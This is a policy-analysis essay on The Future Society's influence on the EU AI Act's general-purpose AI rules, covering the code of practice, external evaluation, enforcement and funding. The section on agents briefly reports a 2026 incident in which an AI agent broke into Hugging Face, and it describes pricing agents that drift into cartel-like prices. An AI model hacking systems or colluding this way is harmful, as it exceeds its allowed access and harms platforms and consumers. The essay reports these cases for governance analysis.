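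Signing the code brings a weaker benefit. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission offered signatories "a reduced administrative burden" and "increased legal certainty", but no presumption of conformity. A signatory can show the AI Office that it did what the code describes. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but has to explain how its own methods meet them. Providers may use different technical means to meet their obligations, as the European Parliament's research service notes (EPRS, 2025).

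The final code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55.

### Who wrote it and who could comment

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs presented the third draft, including Oliver, Peukert, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Another was Rishi Bommasani of Stanford CRFM, which had proposed during the trilogue to sort models by their impact on society. None of The Future Society's known staff was among the thirteen.

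| Version | Published | How outsiders could respond |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Written comments and working group meetings |
| Second draft | December 2024 | A survey, open until 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | A survey, open until 30 March, as well as working group meetings and workshops |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No further round |

Accounts differ on how many people took part. The chairs wrote of "hundreds of participants" in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* gives nearly 1,000, and Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives more than 1,400. The larger numbers may include people who registered but contributed little.

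Commenting on drafts took staff time, and participants had only 19 days to read and respond to the third. The Future Society had declared the equivalent of two full-time posts on EU affairs the previous autumn, while a large developer could give the job to a legal department. Developers could also give the chairs feedback in their own "provider workshops", according to *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For the last round, the Commission also planned workshops for member states, civil society and downstream industry, according to its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

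No public record has been found of The Future Society having a formal role in the drafting. Partnership on AI, another American non-profit, was one of the many participants, and The Future Society may have been too. SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), a conference profile from that April, credits Moës with work on building the Act's "enforcement mechanisms", which could include the code.

### Moës's case for the code

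*Why does the GPAI Code of Practice matter to Europe* (Moës, 2024) began with the companies that build products on other companies' models. Small European firms know little about the models they buy, which, according to Moës, weakens them in negotiations and makes it harder to meet their own duties under the Act. The argument resembles the "market for lemons" in The Future Society's 2021 paper, now applied to general-purpose models. In the hiring example, the software firm could compare what two developers had tested before paying for either model, and a careful developer would benefit from its care.

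But developers write this documentation themselves, which was the Future of Life Institute's objection to model cards in 2023. A code that specifies what the documents should contain makes omissions easier to notice, but someone still has to check whether the contents are true.

Moës also wanted the code to combine legal certainty with flexibility, which is difficult. If the code required 200 hours of testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a developer would know when it had done enough, but within a year 200 hours might be far too few. A requirement to test "adequately" would not go out of date in the same way, but the developer could never be sure it had complied. Moës proposed that the code state what providers must achieve and give them "some latitude" in how they prove it. This would let better evaluation methods develop, but it would also let providers choose easy tests.

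He expected the code to contain "key performance indicators", numbers or other observable signs that a company has carried out a measure. According to techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, the third draft dropped them as a separate element and kept only objectives, commitments and measures. The association described the reorganisation as a way to remove redundancies and make the code clearer. That may well have been the intention, but a company can more easily claim to have carried out a measure that has no indicator attached. For flexibility, the same draft added an appendix on how the AI Office should review and update the code over time.

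Moës argued that most of the influential developers were in the United States or the United Kingdom, neither of which had a comprehensive AI law. If these developers followed the code to sell in Europe, he thought, European practice could fill the gap elsewhere. He also hoped that other governments would copy the measures and the way the EU had drafted them. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) agreed that the code would probably have a global impact, but said it was "hotly debated" how far others will copy EU rules on AI. By then governments were moving away from hard regulation.

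The argument is more persuasive for safety testing than for paperwork. A developer can give its European customers documents that it gives nobody else. But if it tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe and releases the same model in America, American users benefit from the test too.

Moës's last point was about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to control. He argued that the drafters could avoid it by balancing the knowledge of industry leaders with "non-industry expertise". The Future Society offers that expertise, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. Companies know their models best and gain the most from weak rules, and independent chairs at least kept them from writing the text.

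But companies can influence a text without writing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found the safeguards in the third draft "considerably diluted from the first draft". The third draft covered a narrower range of risks, and its protections for whistleblowers seemed weaker. This suggests that experts from outside industry had not kept the earlier safeguards in place, but it doesn't prove industry capture, because the first draft may have asked for more than the Act could support.

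### The dispute over the third draft

The Future Society responded to the third draft of the code with *Closing the Gap*. In the surviving summary, it wrote that a "preliminary analysis" had found room for improvement in "five key areas", but did not name them. It described the code as helping providers of models with systemic risk, so the recommendations were probably more about safety and security than copyright.

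External evaluation was one of the main disputes in that part of the code. Interface, a think tank in Berlin, wanted the code to require third-party assessment unless a provider had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. Interface argued that this would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, so that providers would have reason to trust them with information.

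Industry bodies wanted the code to require less. They thought "serious issues" remained in the third draft and called its external risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. They also objected to the provisions on copyright and transparency.

The fees are probably the smaller part of that burden. In a 2023 memo, The Future Society estimated that an external evaluation of a model like GPT-4 would cost about €161,000, and even several times that would be a small part of the model's total cost. Access is a better objection, because outside testers need computing power, help from the developer's engineers and sometimes a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and each additional person with that access is a security risk. But a developer needs to know before release if its model can help with a serious cyberattack, so paying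 outsiders to report flaws after release isn't enough, even though it requires no special access.

The drafters partly accommodated supporters of outside testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. It also supported the code as a whole, comparing models to car engines because regulators set safety standards for an engine once instead of certifying every car built around it. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had used an engine analogy to argue the opposite in 2023.

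Partnership on AI later welcomed the code's requirement for external evaluations of "some" models, though it wanted more detailed guidance on how to conduct them before and after release. The requirement filled one of the most disputed gaps in the Act. The Future Society had included outside testing in its 2023 cost estimate and presumably approved of the requirement.

The requirement will have little effect if nobody is available to do the work. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Under an exemption like the one Interface proposed, many honest searches for an evaluator could fail in the first few years. Accrediting and training evaluators is therefore more urgent than settling the exact wording of the duty.

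### From chatbots to agents

In 2025 The Future Society also turned to AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running code, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Its report, *Ahead of the Curve: Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, was out by 6 June 2025. Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society presented the report as his organisation's work, although an article published that day, *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents* (Werner, 2025), attributed it to the think tank CEPS.

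In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet described agents in technical terms as general-purpose AI models with scaffolding, and in practical terms by how independently they work and how they interact with the world. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* similarly requires an agent to be able to take in information from its environment and act on it.

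The report's main legal finding was that the Act has requirements for both the model and the agent built on it. Suppose the hiring tool now writes to applicants and books interviews as well as ranking them. The developer of the underlying model has duties under the chapter on general-purpose AI, and the software firm has duties under the chapter on high-risk systems because the agent is still for recruitment.

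The report matched possible safety measures to articles of the Act. In the talk, Staes-Polet accepted that everyone along the value chain has some responsibility, but argued that model providers have a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. The organisation had made a similar argument about information in 2021. This argument works less well for agents than for bias in a model, since the software firm decides which tools the agent can use. A model developer can train its model to be cautious with payments, but may not know that a customer has connected the model to the company bank account.

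By May 2026 the organisation's staff had become more critical. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati asked how providers should deal with risks that arise only when agents interact. For example, two shops might each let an agent set prices, and each agent might raise its prices a little when the other does. Customers could end up paying cartel prices, although no single price change was harmful.

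According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the code acknowledges risks of this kind but gives no guidance on how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. A developer would struggle to test for the pricing problem on its own, since the other shop's agent might run on a competitor's model. Closing this gap would probably require developers to test their agents together, and competitors may be reluctant to give one another access before release.

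*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Experts saw two long-recognised dangers in the attack: loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyberattacks. The Commission lists both among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must already address. The incident therefore tested enforcement of existing duties more than it exposed the gap that Gardhouse and Oueslati had described.

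### The omnibus

No statement by The Future Society on the Digital Omnibus has been found. As of 20 August 2026, the media coverage listed on its *Press Room* page included no title about the omnibus or the enforcement powers that began that month.

Other groups opposed the package outright. Amnesty International (2026) and eight other organisations, including ECNL and European Digital Rights, asked the Parliament and the member states to reject the text agreed on 7 May. They argued that it weakened the Act and made it normal to reopen protections for fundamental rights.

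The omnibus mostly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

For the hiring tool, the Commission proposed duties in 2021 for the software firm but no clear ones for the developer of the model. The developer's duties now apply, while the firm's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. The firm may therefore have the developer's documentation by the time it needs it.

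### Signatures and first enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Soares. X's AI company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed at all. (The Commission's list of more than 180 signatories, published in the summer of 2026, is for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.)

Mistral signed the code even though it had led the campaign against binding rules for models in 2023. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act, so its refusal is less damaging than it would have been under the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed. But the AI Office has to assess Meta's methods without the code as a shared checklist, which is probably more work for both the Office and Meta.

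Between August 2025 and August 2026, model providers had duties, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that compliance for GPT-4 would cost about €1 million, so a large developer would have little financial reason to break the rules if it thought the AI Office was likely to catch it.

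That likelihood depends partly on staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare. The Future Society's memo assumed that a developer would need five people for three months to evaluate one model trained with 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, 36 people could evaluate about seven models at a time if they did nothing else. The Office would not need to repeat all of a developer's tests, but the most advanced models take longer to evaluate.

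The Office has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. The small downstream firms Moës mentioned can use this channel if a developer withholds information, although a firm that depends on a single model may hesitate to report its supplier.

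The information requests of 29 August were the Office's first use of its new powers. According to Mondaq, such a request is legally binding and must set a deadline and warn the company of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the replies are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The companies that had not published training summaries had also stayed out of the Office's informal talks on compliance, so a formal request was the obvious next step for them. The Commission has not named the recipients.

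The Office also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Before the new powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". It is unclear whether The Future Society signed the letter.

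A week after the code was published, Prović (2025) wrote in *From Code to Compliance* that its success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by 6 October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over its resources and the pace of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. No report of a fine against a model provider under the Act has been found so far.

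## Judging how much influence it had

Lawmakers rarely record where an idea came from, so any claim about The Future Society's influence has to rest mostly on indirect evidence. Four kinds would support it:

1. The organisation made its proposal before the idea appeared in an official text.
2. The two texts share specific wording, or an unusual detail that another drafter would be unlikely to choose.
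3. A lawmaker, official or parliamentary assistant says that the proposal made a difference.
4. No other source offered the same idea as early and as clearly.

Testimony would be the strongest evidence of influence, but none of the documents compared below contains any. Interviews with negotiators or academic research on lobbying over the Act could still provide it, so the judgments below are provisional.

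### Why resemblance proves little

A law can resemble a lobbyist's proposal because lawmakers and lobbyists read the same research and reacted to the same products. Negotiators can also influence a group, if it learns what they are considering and asks for something close to it. The Future Society asked for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP when higher and lower figures were already under discussion. Groups also make many requests, and counting only the successful ones overstates their influence. For example, Moës proposed a European Benchmarking Institute in 2022, but the Act does not include one.

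Some invented percentages show the size of the problem. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that The Future Society changed a provision. If it did, the final text would resemble its proposal nine times out of ten. But several other groups wanted much the same thing, so the text would resemble the proposal eight times out of ten anyway. The resemblance then barely changes the reader's estimate:

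(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

Now suppose the text contains an odd phrase from the proposal. Drafters might copy such a phrase only 20% of the time even when a proposal influences them, but would hit on it by chance only 1% of the time:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 83%

### Other sources of the same ideas

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered lawmakers draft articles a month after Moës's briefing on definitions. Brakel and Uuk (2023) updated the institute's requests for the trilogue in *FLI Position Paper*. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* is undated, but it cites a text of 15 June 2023 and treats the negotiations as unfinished. Bas (2023) wrote *RCG Position Paper* for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on catastrophic risks. The Spanish presidency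 and Stanford CRFM made their proposals in the last months of the talks.

| Source | Date | Rules for models | Tiers by training compute | Central office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | May 2022 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI systems | No | No |
| European Parliament | 14 June 2023 | Article 28b | Guidelines on "large training run" thresholds, but no tiers of duties | Independent AI Office |
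| Bruegel | After 15 June 2023 | Full duties for "systemic" models, lighter ones for the rest | Compute as one of several criteria | No |
| Brakel and Uuk | July 2023 | The same duties for models and systems | No | Independent AI Office |
| The Future Society | 27 September 2023 | Models separate from generative AI systems | Yes | In another paper, of uncertain date |
| Bas | October 2023 | Strict duties for "frontier" models | Yes, from 10^24 FLOP | Independent AI Office |
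| Spanish presidency | October to November 2023 | Duties for all models, more for the "very capable" | Yes | Some enforcement powers for the Commission alone |
| Stanford CRFM | 1 December 2023 | Disclosure for all models, more duties for "high-impact" ones | No, by impact on society | AI Office to set the threshold |

### Separate rules for models

The Future Society did not put general-purpose AI on the lawmakers' agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute, Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI systems to its first compromise text when it held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021. The Future Society's earliest surviving legal wording dates from April 2022. By May 2022, several parliamentary committees had suggested changes or offered their own approaches, and Axel Voss, a German MEP, had included a version of the Future of Life Institute's definition in a draft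 opinion for the legal affairs committee.

Duties for developers also had other early supporters. ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, warned that without them the whole burden of compliance would fall on the companies using the systems. The Future of Life Institute made the same case in draft legal text, which would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, register their systems and submit to a conformity assessment involving a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products under EU law. No surviving document from The Future Society in 2022 is as specific about duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) lists more work from the same period, including 18 recommendations on the Act from early 2022. The Parliament adopted Article 28b three months before The Future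 Society published its blueprint.

The Future Society has a better claim to credit for a narrower idea, the separation of models from the generative AI systems built on them. The Future of Life Institute was not the source of the Act's separation, since Brakel and Uuk of the institute opposed dividing general-purpose AI into classes with different duties. They feared that a developer might stop European firms from building on its system to escape the duties for foundation models. They thought Anthropic's Claude was not a foundation model under the Parliament's approach, because the company offered it only as a stand-alone product.

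Some of the wording also matches. The Future Society wrote about "GPAI models" in September 2023, nearly eight weeks before the Commission's compromise replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". But the Council's text already referred to general-purpose AI *systems* and the Parliament's to foundation *models*, so a Commission lawyer seeking a compromise could have combined the two terms without help. Article 28b also already distinguished foundation models from generative AI systems.

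The Future Society was therefore one of several supporters of duties for developers and did not originate them. It may have helped clarify the distinction between models and systems, but the evidence for this is weak because it rests on a single, rather obvious term.

### Tiers set by training compute

The dates make it more plausible that The Future Society influenced the tiers. Its blueprint appeared a few weeks before the October meeting at which Spain presented its plan, and both used compute to identify the most capable models. But a presidency starts drafting well before outsiders see its plan, so a few weeks left little time for a new idea to affect it. Spain's third tier, based on user numbers, also had no counterpart in the blueprint.

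Parts of the idea were already in the Parliament's June text. Bas quotes a clause requiring the AI Office to issue guidelines on the thresholds at which training a foundation model counts as a "large training run". The text also required developers to state in their technical documentation how much computing power they had used. Neither clause created a stricter tier, but lawmakers who had adopted both did not need an outside group to suggest that the size of a training run might matter.

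Bruegel proposed the tiers themselves, possibly before the blueprint. It wanted the full set of duties to apply only to "systemic" foundation models, because their developers would tend to be large enough to afford compliance and because a mistake by a small firm with few customers would do less damage. Its suggested criteria included training compute, data sources, money invested and, after release, downloads or revenue.

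Bruegel's vocabulary is much closer to that of the adopted Act, which has models with "systemic risk" and no Type-II models. The Act also lets the Commission consider several criteria when it designates a model. Judged by shared wording, Bruegel has a stronger claim to influence than The Future Society. But Bruegel took its structure from the Digital Services Act, the EU law that puts the strictest duties on very large online platforms. EU drafters knew that law well and could have borrowed from it directly.

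Bruegel's acknowledgements make the direction of influence even harder to establish. The article thanks Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office in the Parliament, for "extensive helpful feedback" and cites a forthcoming paper of his as a source for its criteria, so at least some ideas were moving from the Parliament to the think tanks. Moës had worked at Bruegel before joining The Future Society, so even these two proposals may not be fully independent.

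At the end of October, the American executive order set reporting thresholds in FLOP. This gave negotiators an example from a government about three weeks before the Commission proposed compute as the first test for systemic risk. Stanford CRFM described its own two tiers as "in line with Spain", and listed the Parliament's position, a G7 code of conduct and the executive order among its inspirations for the duties.

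The most specific part of The Future Society's request was a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Bas had recommended the same figure in October, when he counted only seven models above it. The blueprint's threshold is unknown, so The Future Society may have suggested the figure first. The negotiators chose 10^25, but if they had chosen 10^24, there would at least be an unusual detail to trace.

Of the three ideas, The Future Society most plausibly influenced compute tiers. It published a detailed case for them just as the negotiators were looking for an alternative to uniform duties. But Spain might well have proposed much the same plan anyway, and no document shows that Spanish officials used the blueprint.

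### A central AI Office

The proposal for the AI Office came from the Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, most likely in November 2022. According to PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook*, which summarises a Euractiv report on their amendments, the independent body would have answered to the Parliament and the Council.

In its 2021 paper, The Future Society asked for governance capacity only in general terms. Its later paper on the subject, *Giving Agency to the AI Act*, has no confirmed date, but Bas cites "Moës et al., 2023" for the view that an independent office would be a particularly effective way to enforce the Act. If this is *Giving Agency to the AI Act*, it appeared after the co-rapporteurs' amendments, so it may have helped to defend the idea but could not have been its source.

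Some businesses also supported the idea. In an open letter signed by 60 companies and business associations, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had asked for a board with a wider mandate. Brakel and Uuk supported the Parliament's version in July 2023 and wanted developers to tell the office about planned releases.

Negotiators dropped the plan for an independent body. The European Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision before the Act became law, and that decision does not change the functions of the Commission's other departments.

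The Future Society's smaller request, for a dialogue between developers and authorities, may be a better lead than its request for an AI Office because it is more distinctive. Cause IQ's *The Future Society*, a profile based on American tax filings, reproduces the organisation's description of its European work, which lists three recommendations: a regime for general-purpose AI, an AI Office and "a dialogue mechanism between developers and authorities". The Parliament's June 2023 text gave the AI Office the task of holding a "regular dialogue" with developers of foundation models. The filing covers 2023 but does not date the request, so pursuing this lead would require a paper or email dated before June.

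For the AI Office as a whole, the surviving evidence shows a supporter and gives no sign of an originator.

### What observers have said

The Future Society has been fairly modest about its own effect. In its tax filing, it says it gave policymakers "input" and made "concrete recommendations", but it claims no results. In its January 2024 statement, it praised the AI Office and the rules for general-purpose AI models without taking credit for either.

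Outside specialists read its work. Uuk and colleagues analysed Moës's definitions, and Hacker cited the cost memo. Bas used the 2023 paper by Moës and co-authors for a second idea, that developers of frontier models should have a compliance function, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. These citations show influence on other people advising lawmakers, but they are weaker evidence of influence on the lawmakers themselves. Hacker was also writing after the deal.

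Table.Media, a German publisher of political newsletters, hosts a copy of The Future Society's memo, so the memo circulated beyond the organisation's own website. Some of the publisher's readers probably worked on the Act, but the hosted copy is not evidence that anyone changed a position after reading the memo.

Other accounts of the debate leave The Future Society out. When Stanford CRFM surveyed the main positions on 1 December 2023, it named the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and the Future of Life Institute among the civil society groups arguing for rules on foundation models. The Future Society's absence suggests a lower public profile, although it could still have been effective in meetings. The law firm CMS attributes the change in the Act to the success of generative AI, which made rules based only on intended use seem insufficient. ChatGPT could therefore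 have pushed lawmakers towards rules on models whichever groups were lobbying them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, published Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The paper shows what Google asked for but contains nothing about The Future Society's effect. InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*, a profile from a conservative American research group, describes the organisation's funding and proposals but not whether any of the proposals succeeded.

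### Who pays for the work

The Future Society was a small organisation while lawmakers were writing most of the Act. InfluenceWatch puts its revenue at $469,326 in 2019 and $755,388 in 2021. Cause IQ reports $2.17 million for 2023, almost three times the 2021 figure. Kindora's *Future Society Inc*, another profile compiled from tax filings, gives $3.4 million for 2024. This revenue funded all of its work, including projects in Africa and the United States.

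In 2019, The Future Society earned most of its revenue from services, and a third came from grants and contributions. By 2023, grants and contributions made up 97%.

| Funder | Disclosed amount |
|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €101,592 in 2021; a later listing shows a grant of $1 million |
| Laidir Foundation | $300,000, to "improve AI governance" |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $250,000 in 2022 |
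| Future of Life Institute | $155,000 in two grants |
| Vanguard Charitable | $126,000 |
| Minderoo Foundation | €74,075 in 2021 |
| Founders Pledge | $47,000 |

The Mozilla Foundation and the Jain Family Institute have also given grants. The figures for the Future of Life Institute, Vanguard Charitable and Founders Pledge come from Kindora and may be unreliable, because Kindora's total for foundation grants is more than twice the sum of the grants it lists.

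Two of these names reveal little about the original donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants. The organization managing the fund is listed as the funder, and the public usually cannot see who recommended the grant. The Future of Life Institute's grants matter because they financially link it to The Future Society, and the two look like separate advocates for rules on general-purpose AI. The listing does not date the grants, so they may have come after the negotiations.

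LobbyFacts, which uses data from the EU Transparency Register, counted seven high-level meetings between The Future Society and the Commission by September 2024. None of the organisation's lobbyists was accredited to the Parliament. Its register entry gives no lobbying costs, because non-commercial organisations have not had to declare them since September 2021.

Critics of AI safety groups argue that a few wealthy donors have tilted the policy debate towards extreme risks from future models and away from harms that people already suffer, such as biased hiring software or fake sexual images. Some of The Future Society's record fits this criticism. Its compute tiers were best suited to dangers from the most capable models and could miss image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

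Other parts fit less well. The organisation trained judges with UNESCO, worried in 2021 about buyers who could not assess the quality of AI products, and listed concentration of power among the problems its blueprint addressed. Its donors have included foundations with broader interests, such as Mozilla's. A donor may choose a group for the views it already holds, so a grant for AI governance does not show that the money changed the group's views.

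Supporters can also point to the technology companies' resources. Google, Meta and Microsoft each declare millions of euros a year in the same register for lobbying the EU alone, while The Future Society spent about $1.9 million on all its activities in 2024, according to Kindora. Companies can send engineers and lawyers to every consultation, and some supply the models that officials want to understand. Two full-time posts seem to offset only part of that advantage.

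That reply is convincing about the balance between companies and non-profits, but less so about the balance among non-profits, where a group working on discrimination or surveillance may struggle to find a million-dollar donor. That complaint would be easier to assess if we knew who recommended the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's grants.
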